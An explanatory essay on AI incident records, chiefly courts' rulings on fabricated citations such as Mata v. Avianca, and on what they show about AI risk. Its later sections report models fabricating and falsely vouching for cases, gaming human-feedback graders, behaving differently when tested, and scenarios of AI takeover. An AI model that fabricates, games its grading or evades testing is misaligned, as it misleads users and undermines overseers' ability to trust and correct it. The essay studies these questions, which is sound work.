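# Real-world AI incidents as evidence about AI risk: what a record of professional mistakes shows and does not show

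## The record of AI mistakes in professional work

AI incident databases are public records of events in which the use or failure of an AI system caused harm. Most entries come from court decisions, news reports and tips from volunteers, and the best-known concern court filings that cite nonexistent cases. *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023, made that problem famous. Lawyers, regulators and AI researchers use these databases as evidence about how dangerous AI is, but they draw opposite conclusions.

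Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a metal serving cart that, he said, struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which he took for "a super search engine". In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel reviewed the log of Schwartz's prompts. Schwartz first asked for an argument that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for the claim. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT described cases that no court had decided.

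Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases in it. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Neither man withdrew the brief. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, and the lawyers filed excerpts, which also came from ChatGPT. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, began with one passenger's death and then moved to a different passenger's overbooked flight. Its docket number belonged to another case, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued the ruling confirmed that it was not authentic. Schwartz had already searched for *Varghese* and failed to find it. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, the answer was that it "does indeed exist". He did not admit where the cases came from until 25 May, three weeks after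 Castel raised the possibility of sanctions.

Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 between them, and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers largely for what they did after the warnings, including LoDuca's false claim that he was on vacation, and wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean in March or April. The episode therefore involved one failure by a model and a series of failures by people, and much of the argument over such cases is about how to divide the blame between the model and the people using it.

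Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his own as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two big commercial databases of American case law, both loaded the fake opinion's text, with working links from its citations. Within a few days the publishers had replaced the text with an image.

Engineers call output like *Varghese* a hallucination, but fabrication is a plainer word for false content that a model presents as fact. An AI incident is a recorded event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system did harm. *Mata* qualifies on Castel's account of the damage, which includes the time and money an opponent spends exposing the fakes. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but was stopped by a safeguard or luck. The lawyers who defended Schwartz's firm at the sanctions stage had one when they listed three of the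 invented cases in their own brief's table of authorities, then caught and corrected the mistake themselves. Some databases count near misses along with incidents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, also uses the term AI hazard for an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet. For example, a research product that sometimes invents citations would be a hazard even before any customer had filed one.

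### The database of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar who teaches data analysis in Paris, started his collection in April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was on fabrication in legal work. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His rule for inclusion is narrower than most press accounts suggest. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on false material generated by AI, and discussed it more than in passing. An opponent's accusation alone does not qualify. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, which he describes as a judgment call.

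Each row in the database records one decision, however many fabrications the filing contained. *Mata* is a single row, in which Charlotin codes ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. An earlier entry dates from six weeks before Castel's ruling, when the Court of Appeal of Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a man who represented himself and found that he had cited fictitious authorities. The database includes that decision even though the court said only that a program such as ChatGPT had perhaps helped with some of his submissions.

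The list has grown quickly. In late May 2025 it had 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had hoped the publicity around *Mata* would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 cases by 29 December, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 on 10 October, and Robert reported 2,334 on 23 November.

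The quarterly figures for 2026, by contrast, fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. They add up to 1,390. If Charlotin sorts cases by the date of the decision, the remaining 944 cases on his list come from earlier years, over 200 more than the list held at the end of December 2025. Many decisions evidently reach him months late, so the counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise somewhat.

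Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) cautioned that Charlotin had not openly documented the details of his data collection, and advised treating the finer numbers with caution. Westlaw and Lexis offer a partial check on the database's completeness because they now put a warning notice on any decision that discusses invented citations. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 889 such decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, against 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database. The three counts are close for federal courts (673 on Lexis, 645 on Westlaw and about 720 in the database) but differ more for state courts (216, 152 and about 340). This makes sense because federal filings sit in one central system and state filings do not, and the vast majority of American cases go to state courts, as Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal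 Work Against Real Court Records*. If the database misses many decisions, they are most likely from state courts.

Lawyers' mistakes account for fewer than half of the entries. In June 2026 about 60% of the American cases came from people representing themselves (pro se litigants) and about 40% from attorneys. Worldwide, Hicks counted more than 800 decisions involving licensed lawyers among the 2,000 or so on the list by November. People without a lawyer benefit most from a free drafting tool but are least able to check its output. The court rulings collected in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describe people who have no access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent a case. The remaining entries include expert witnesses and judges. A court in Darmstadt cut an expert witness's fee to nothing over a fabricated submission, and Colombia's Supreme Court quashed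 an order in which a judge had relied on false quotations.

Most of the lawyers involved worked in small practices. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms in 114 American cases from the database, dated June 2023 to early October 2025. Half were solo practitioners, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Firms of more than a thousand lawyers appeared twice. She did not compare these figures with small firms' share of all court filings, so they do not establish that a solo practitioner is more likely to file fabricated material than an associate at a large firm. Pfefferkorn does mention heavy caseloads and thin support staff, which would be a reason to expect it.

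Which AI system produced the false text is usually unknown. Courts identified a tool in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, and half of those involved ChatGPT. The share was no higher in October 2026, when Vaquill went through the database's download file and found the tool entered as "Implied" or "Unidentified" for 466 of the 587 American entries that involve a lawyer. The tools that courts did name include products sold specifically to lawyers, such as those of Westlaw and LexisNexis. ChatGPT is named most often, but that may be only because more people use it. With so many tools unidentified, nobody can use the database to rank models by how often they invent things, or to tell whether an old model or a current one produced the text. In some of the "Implied" entries, the judge only inferred that a chatbot was involved because a cited source did not exist.

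The penalty is usually small, if there is one. Fifty entries in Charlotin's table, dated between 4 and 17 November 2025, give a fair sample of what courts do. He lists no sanction for 21 of them and only a warning for another 11. Four include a sum of money, the largest being $28,000 against a lawyer in Colorado, of which $25,000 was costs. In one entry without a sanction, a plaintiff in Indiana got the court's permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index" and filled it with more fabrications. Lawyers are treated more severely than the sample as a whole, as one would expect, since they hold professional licences. But Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 American lawyer entries, and a median of $3,000 among those with a dollar figure. At the high end, the lawyers' side in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, faced $110,204 in penalties and fees.

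Charlotin looks for AI, but Tom Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched public Canadian decisions both for explicit discussion of AI and for the phrases judges use when they cannot verify a cited case. Between January 2024 and 10 March 2026, he found at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions from 42 courts and tribunals. Seven of the decisions came in 2024, 80 in 2025, and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. The court found or presumed that AI was the source in 82 decisions and did not establish the source in the other 29. Self-represented people had filed the fictitious cases in 87 decisions, or 78%, a larger share than in the United States.

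Macintosh Zheng is building a citation checker, so he benefits if the problem looks large. However, his figures come from published rulings that anyone can look up, and he probably undercounts the fake cases. In 54 of the decisions, the judge mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them, so Zheng's count of 211 is a minimum. Neither his count nor Charlotin's includes fakes that both the judge and the opposing side missed.

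### Cases outside the courts

Courts are unusually good at catching fabrication because the opposing side has good reason to look up each citation, and a judge then records what went wrong. Other professions have no such routine, and their mistakes tend to surface when an outsider who knows the subject happens to notice them.

The Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for the federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the "targeted compliance framework", the rules for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published it in July 2025. Newsday (2025) reported that it contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment and references to academic papers that do not exist. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, said he had raised the alarm. After a journalist forwarded a welfare academic's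 concerns, the department asked Deloitte for an explanation by close of business the same day. A corrected version appeared in October. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, a little more than a fifth of the contract's original value of about A$440,000.

In Britain, West Midlands Police cited a football match that never took place in its intelligence on the risks of letting supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv attend a match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham, on 6 November 2025. The fictitious match was between Maccabi and West Ham. The authorities barred the visiting fans. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI before acknowledging that the fictitious match came from Microsoft's Copilot. As in *Mata*, nobody checked a plausible detail, and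 weeks of denial followed. But the match was one item in a larger file, and it is unclear whether the ban would have gone ahead without it.

### How the general databases gather their entries

The police case also appears in two of the general collections, which cover all kinds of AI harm and gather their entries in quite different ways.

The AI Incident Database covers events that someone has written about and someone has submitted. Anyone can submit a news article or other document. Editors review it and file it under a numbered incident, which can include many reports. For example, they filed the *Guardian* article *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026) as report 6925 under incident 1400. They worded the incident's title with some caution, writing that the police "Reportedly Relied" on erroneous intelligence from Copilot.

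The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies mainly on software to scan the international press, group articles that appear to describe the same event, and classify the event as an incident or a hazard. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026) includes a summary labelled "AI generated" and explains the classification on the grounds that Copilot malfunctioned, the error reached a police report, and the resulting ban harmed the club's supporters. A notice warns readers not to treat the contents as the OECD's official views. The summary states that the false information "led to" the ban, whereas Computing wrote that Copilot's output had partly informed it. A reader who counted entries without opening the underlying articles would come away with a stronger causal claim than the journalists made.

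The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database by type of risk, apparent cause and severity of harm. Readers can use it to see how many entries concern, say, fraud or discrimination. Because the tracker doesn't collect reports itself, a trend that appears in both its charts and the database counts as one piece of evidence, not two.

These totals cannot be added to Charlotin's. He counts rulings, the AI Incident Database counts events that people submit, and the OECD counts events that its software picks out of the news. Adding them could count the same fake brief three times and still miss many others.

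### What the record is evidence for

In nearly all the professional cases described here, a model produced false text and a person passed it on. The larger dispute about AI concerns systems with fewer people between the model's output and its effects. An AI agent takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and its mistakes can take effect before anyone has checked its work. Researchers worry in particular about misalignment, a gap between what an AI system does or aims at and what its developers or users intend. *Varghese* fits that description in a loose sense, since Schwartz wanted real law and got a made-up case. It is harder to say whether this is the kind of behaviour that worries those researchers, or what it shows about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control over AI. None of the listed court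 filings involved harm near that scale.

People who know the court database well disagree even about how alarming it is by itself. At the end of 2025, Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it "just is metastasizing in size." Eleven months later, when Charlotin's list had more than three times as many cases, he told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

More entries will not settle the disagreement, because the problem is what an entry can prove. An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Two thousand rulings on invented citations are about what we would expect if a very large number of hurried people were using an imperfect tool. They may also be what we would expect if developers could not reliably control what their systems do. To the extent that the list is equally likely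 under both explanations, it gives no reason to prefer either. Which claims about AI does this record make more likely, and by how much?

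## The view that present harms deserve the attention

Many critics of the AI industry think the record of harms matters regardless of what it implies about catastrophe. AI systems have already helped put innocent people in police cells and have made up legal cases that ended up before judges, and these critics want lawmakers to deal with such harms before hypothetical ones. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna are probably the best known of these critics. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) describes a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI wiping out humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such estimates "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact".

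Their own examples include two people wrongly arrested by Detroit police. In January 2020, officers arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because software had matched his driver's licence photo to a still from a video of someone else's theft. Three years later, police arrested Porcha Woodruff over a stolen car and held her for eleven hours. She was eight months pregnant, and the thief in the footage was not visibly pregnant. In January 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) reported that immediate risks still concerned Bender more than harm to humanity.

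Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), though they think much more highly of the technology. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. They call current models very impressive and accept that a superintelligent AI could in principle cause human extinction, which they consider extremely unlikely. So the view does not depend on AI being weak. Hanna and Bender's Scientific American essay, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024), denied that language models can reason. That claim has become harder to defend, but the argument about priorities doesn't depend on it.

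### From documented harms to policy

The argument begins with the claim that documented harms offer better evidence than predicted ones, because researchers can interview the victims and trace the cause. People can then propose remedies and find out whether they work. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*, Bender listed questions that anyone can ask about an automated system without knowing how it works: what goes in and what comes out, how the developer evaluated it, who might be harmed, and what recourse they would have. If nobody will answer, she considers that a strong reason to refuse the system.

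Speculative harms are much harder to act on. Ryan Calo, a law professor who specialises in AI, asked in The Wire Science (2023) what action to reduce the risk of extinction would look like. He expected vague white papers, a series of workshops, and donations to computer science labs willing to use the right language. This criticism was fairer in 2023 than it is now, because governments, companies and philanthropies have since begun to fund technical research on keeping AI systems under control. But nobody can yet tell whether that research would prevent a disaster, while a clerk needs only minutes to check whether a cited case exists.

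Richards and colleagues then point out that governments pass only so many laws each year, and that academics and funders also have to choose what to prioritize. They add that addressing the two kinds of risk can require conflicting rules. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense for stopping an uncontrollable system from spreading, but it may hinder efforts to make AI more transparent or prevent monopolies. The argument about conflicting rules is better than the one about attention, because a bigger budget would not remove the conflict.

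People who hold this view also argue that work on present harms helps with distant ones, since people who learn to resist AI-assisted scammers will be harder for a more capable system to manipulate. Making extinction a priority, they say, may weaken work on known harms. But work on present harms helps with distant ones only where the two share a remedy. Training people to spot manipulation might help with both, but stricter rules for police use of facial recognition would do little about an AI system that its developers could not shut down.

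If documented harms are the ones people can act on, and acting on one risk means doing less about another, then policy should focus on documented harms. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that investigates automated systems, accepts most of this but also takes long-term risks seriously. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects to making artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level ability in every area, the sole focus. The paper mainly criticizes a calculation that multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by the value of all future generations. The product outweighs anything that affects only people alive now, including violations of their rights. The paper argues that research on near-term and long-term risks could otherwise inform each other, but that under this calculation the long-term risks always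 override the near-term ones.

Loi and colleagues also describe how present harms could lead to catastrophe. Rights violations could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to cooperate against a later threat to everyone's survival. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, though they concede that their charge of neglect needs empirical research.

Bender and Hanna, Calo and AlgorithmWatch all argue that talk of extinction suits the industry. Calo gives two reasons: focusing on a hypothetical threat costs a company less than fixing errors and bias in its products, and a technology that could end the world sounds like a good investment. He also believes that most signatories of the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement from May 2023, were sincere. A company's motive for a warning is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it does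 not show that the warning is wrong.

### What follows for courts, litigants and vendors

Invented citations are a small part of these writers' evidence, but they suit the argument well because the harm is easy to establish. Pfefferkorn, who leaves catastrophic risk aside in her analysis of the court cases, describes who is harmed besides the sanctioned lawyer. Clients depend on these briefs in criminal prosecutions and in cases about whether parents keep their parental rights. Judges have to keep nonexistent cases out of their own opinions.

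She is angriest on behalf of people without lawyers, who are the larger group in the American cases. Most people in the United States cannot afford a lawyer, and she calls it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by the free or cheap tools they turned to instead. Hanna and Bender had earlier criticised companies' pitch that chatbots could remedy the shortage of legal aid.

However, a list of mistakes leaves out the people the tools helped. According to MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), a study of 4.5 million federal civil cases found that people representing themselves brought 16.8% of lawsuits in 2025, up from 11% in 2022. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study cannot prove AI caused the increase. Some of the new suits may also have no merit. But TechSpot reported that Judge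 Michael Scudder of a federal appeals court sees "great promise" for access to justice in the technology. Policy based only on the record of harms would ignore that possible benefit.

Pfefferkorn wants vendors not to oversell their products or hide the flaws, especially in legal research tools. A lawsuit is now testing whether the law requires more of them. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman challenge a settlement she had already agreed to. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* quotes the complaint, which attributes 21 motions to her use of the chatbot. Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In May OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that the insurer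 should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

The court cases also raise a problem for the premise about known remedies. The known remedy for an invented citation is to look it up, yet dozens of new cases followed the American Bar Association's formal warning of July 2024. Pfefferkorn suggests that every court could require lawyers to declare that they understand AI can make mistakes, and that every state bar could require training, but she expects some lawyers to sign the declaration and cite fake cases anyway. Neither measure would reach people without lawyers.

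### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

The charge of distraction is partly a claim about how readers react, and researchers have tested that part. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

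One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items from real news in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second and third studies also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

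The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capacity to cause present harms, and in the first study they raised them by 0.18 points. Even people who had just read about catastrophe thought present harms were more likely. In the second study, however, the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger third study.

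This is good evidence that worrying about extinction does not stop readers from worrying about bias or misinformation. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went further, calling the distraction claim untrue.

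The experiments cannot support that conclusion. Richards and colleagues were worried about legislatures, funders and researchers as well as the public. Survey participants can rate every risk highly without giving anything up, but a legislature that spends its session on one bill has less time for others. The experiments also measured opinions after five headlines, whereas lobbying and news coverage can go on for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, similarly treats the result as evidence about individuals that does not settle the question of funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

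What evidence there is about institutions comes mostly from 2023, when warnings of extinction first received wide coverage. It comes in five kinds:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Joy Buolamwini, a leading researcher on bias in facial recognition, called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction.
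- **Searches.** Google searches for most AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose after the warnings. In a simple statistical model, more interest in extinction risk went with less interest in copyright and more in Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, and most other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
- **Followers.** Bender and other prominent critics gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
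- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after $0.57 million over five years in 2021. It also renewed its support for Hanna's institute. That November, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms.
- **Environmentalism.** Concern about climate change does not seem to have made governments forget air pollution. Rich countries had largely brought it under control before they took up the climate.

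None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Funding for work on present harms might have grown faster, and 2023 is too early to see the full effect on grants or laws. The same problem affects the evidence on the other side. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, directed to AI safety research focused on alignment, but they do not show that any of it would otherwise have gone to victims of facial recognition. Campaigners have begun to doubt that extinction holds the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when messages mention nearer harms such as lost jobs.

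### How researchers rank the risks

Surveys of AI researchers can support or undercut the present-harms view, depending on the question. In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 of them. According to Karanam, a member of the team, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. Tech Brew (2025) reports that when asked about specific concerns, 77% chose misinformation and 65% chose the use of personal data without consent. It cautions that the survey predated reasoning models.

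An open question like this records a person's chief worry, and someone who sees a real chance of extinction may still name misinformation. When the research group AI Impacts asked directly for the probability of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, half the respondents said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main American association, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed a doomer's perspective.

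The most detailed recent ranking, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), puts present and future risks on one scale. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design), competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. On average, they estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The average estimate was 10% or higher for 18 of the 24 risks.

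This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the industry and a few philosophers are preoccupied with catastrophe. But $100 billion in losses is far less severe than extinction, and the experts' list does not divide neatly into present and future harms. False information is already a documented harm. The experts ranked overreliance on AI and unsafe use eighth among their concerns but twentieth by severity, and a legal brief full of invented cases could count as either false information or overreliance.

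Saeri and colleagues say that the percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, which is close to AlgorithmWatch's complaint. It is also unclear whose belief should count. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. They may be less concerned because they don't know the arguments, or people who already worry may be more likely to read the research.

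Recorded harms give another ranking of risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the AI Incident Database with the risks that researchers and developers write about. Malicious use, mostly fraud and manipulation, made up 22% of recorded harms, 17% of researchers' risks and only 4% of developers'. This supports the complaint that experts neglect harms that are already happening. However, overreliance made up only 2% of recorded harms, even though courts have issued thousands of rulings on invented citations. A government that wanted to base its priorities on recorded harms would first have to choose among records that rank them differently.

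### Harms that no record can contain yet

The main objection to the present-harms view is that a record of past harms cannot include an unprecedented one. Until the first catastrophe of a given kind happens, the record will contain none, whether the risk is large or negligible. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. The title means that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to justify attention.

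Richards and colleagues reply that this reasoning can justify any fear. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If the possible harm is infinite, any probability above zero is enough, and evidence no longer matters. They note that humanity spends little on deflecting asteroids, although a large one could wipe it out.

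The reply works against arguments that rely on infinite costs and tiny probabilities, but few of the surveyed experts were reasoning that way. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can think it urgent without assuming infinite costs. AlgorithmWatch would answer that the 10% is only an opinion, since no one has observed repeated trials. By that standard, Richards and colleagues are also only giving an opinion when they call extinction by AI "extremely unlikely". The asteroid comparison has the same weakness, because astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

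Richards and colleagues have a better answer, which is that warning signs would precede an AI catastrophe. An AI system would need people until mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without them, and it could not use weapons of mass destruction unless someone gave it control of them. They call these steps checkpoints, at which people could notice the danger and intervene. Their position is therefore testable, but it depends on people recognising the warnings. Some researchers believe that the incident record already contains some.

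## The view that small failures are early signs of a control problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, expect AI to kill everyone if developers use anything like today's methods to build systems much smarter than people. *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that the fake court cases AI produces "reveal both a limitation and a misalignment". The model is limited because it lacks the case law, and misaligned because it supplies a citation anyway, although the user only wanted real ones. Many people, by contrast, take such blunders as a sign that AI is too weak to worry about.

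### The argument from the legal brief

A language model first learns by predicting text that people have written, and training adjusts it so that its output gets closer to that text. Real briefs are full of citations, and lawyers don't file briefs saying they don't know the relevant case law. So when a model doesn't know the precedent, an invented case in the right format is closer to a real brief than an admission of ignorance would be, and training has rewarded the closer text. The supplement shows two passages on police force, one citing real cases and the other made-up ones. Both state a legal principle and then cite two cases with volume, page, court and year, so a reader would have to look up the cases to know which passage was usable.

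According to the supplement, models still invent cases when told to admit what they don't know. The instruction makes the model imitate a lawyer who would admit ignorance, but this imaginary lawyer knows the precedents and so has no ignorance to admit. *Mata* fits this account. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it said yes, as a lawyer who has just cited a case normally would. But a statistical account, in which models guess because a guess scores better than a blank, would predict much the same answer. The supplement gives no figures for how often the instruction works.

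The supplement's main text contrasts what AIs "actually try to do", such as sound like a confident lawyer, with what users want from them. A footnote adds that the model may have no literal motive to imitate anyone. It might have sixteen motives that happen to add up to imitation, or internal machinery that the word "motivation" doesn't fit. The remaining claim, that training on text prediction gave models a habit nobody intended, is modest and hard to deny. Later training could in theory remove the habit. According to the supplement, however, as of mid-2025 training for user satisfaction had instead taught models to flatter people, and the models still hallucinated.

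### What else has to be true

The argument from this gap to a catastrophe needs three more premises: that the gap persists as models become more capable, that more capable systems act on it with much larger effects, and that people fail to correct those systems in time.

The court record is good evidence for the starting point, since it contains more than two thousand decisions about people who needed accurate law and filed convincing fabrications. It is weaker evidence that the gap persists. Courts were still issuing these rulings in November 2026, more than three years after *Mata*, so fabrication has continued through several generations of models. But the premise is about the most capable models, and courts rarely identify the tool. Some of the recent fabrications may come from old or free models.

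The gap would also have to persist in situations where a failure would be disastrous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on roughly these grounds in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter", and he hopes that developers can control the motives and options of such systems well enough to use their labour in making the next generation safe. If he is right, developers can tolerate many odd habits, such as citing a fake precedent in a motion about an airline's liability, provided none of them appears where it would be disastrous.

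The court record offers almost no evidence on the premise about larger effects. A model wrote text and a person filed it. The full argument for catastrophe concerns systems that pursue goals. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped write, argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every ability, would very likely be goal-oriented and very likely have the wrong goals. A habit of producing text that resembles a brief is very different from pursuing a goal. Nothing about *Varghese* suggests that ChatGPT was pursuing an aim it would have defended against Castel.

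The record can't be used to test whether correction fails, because it includes only fabrications that somebody caught. ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that *Varghese* was a real case, but it did nothing to stop Avianca's lawyers from searching for it. The pessimists have a better argument in developers' failure to fix hallucinations. A fix would be lucrative, as the supplement points out, and many people had been working on one for several years without success. According to the supplement, this could mean either that a solution is close or that the problem is unusually hard to solve.

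### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano believes the premises that the court record leaves open, based on other evidence. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. He later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off relatively gradually and be made safe, so his alarm carries more weight than it would from someone who had always predicted disaster.

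Christiano opened the first of the 2026 Hinton Lectures, in Toronto on 9 November, by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him explaining that in a takeover, AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" over the three years if development continued as fast as possible.

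A week later, in a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next twelve months was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. Like the surveyed experts' percentages, his figures are beliefs, not measured frequencies.

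People who hold this view worry that training rewards models for scoring well, which is not the same as helping. A rater can only reward an answer that looks good, so a wrong answer that the rater likes earns the same reward as a right one, and training strengthens whatever produced it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Hinton consider reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) a temporary patch, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex. Experimenters have begun to test whether training makes models seek reward in this way.

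Christiano's account differs from the supplement's, which is about imitation. An invented court case could come from either process, because it resembles what lawyers write and would also please a rater who didn't look it up.

In his later lectures, Christiano explained why he expects correction to fail. Models can notice when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so a good test result may not predict how they will behave in use. Developers also keep going because they expect a competitor to continue if they stop. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as worrying that the "brakes" on AI development may already be "not good enough" and saying that developers should probably slow down immediately. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of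 models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

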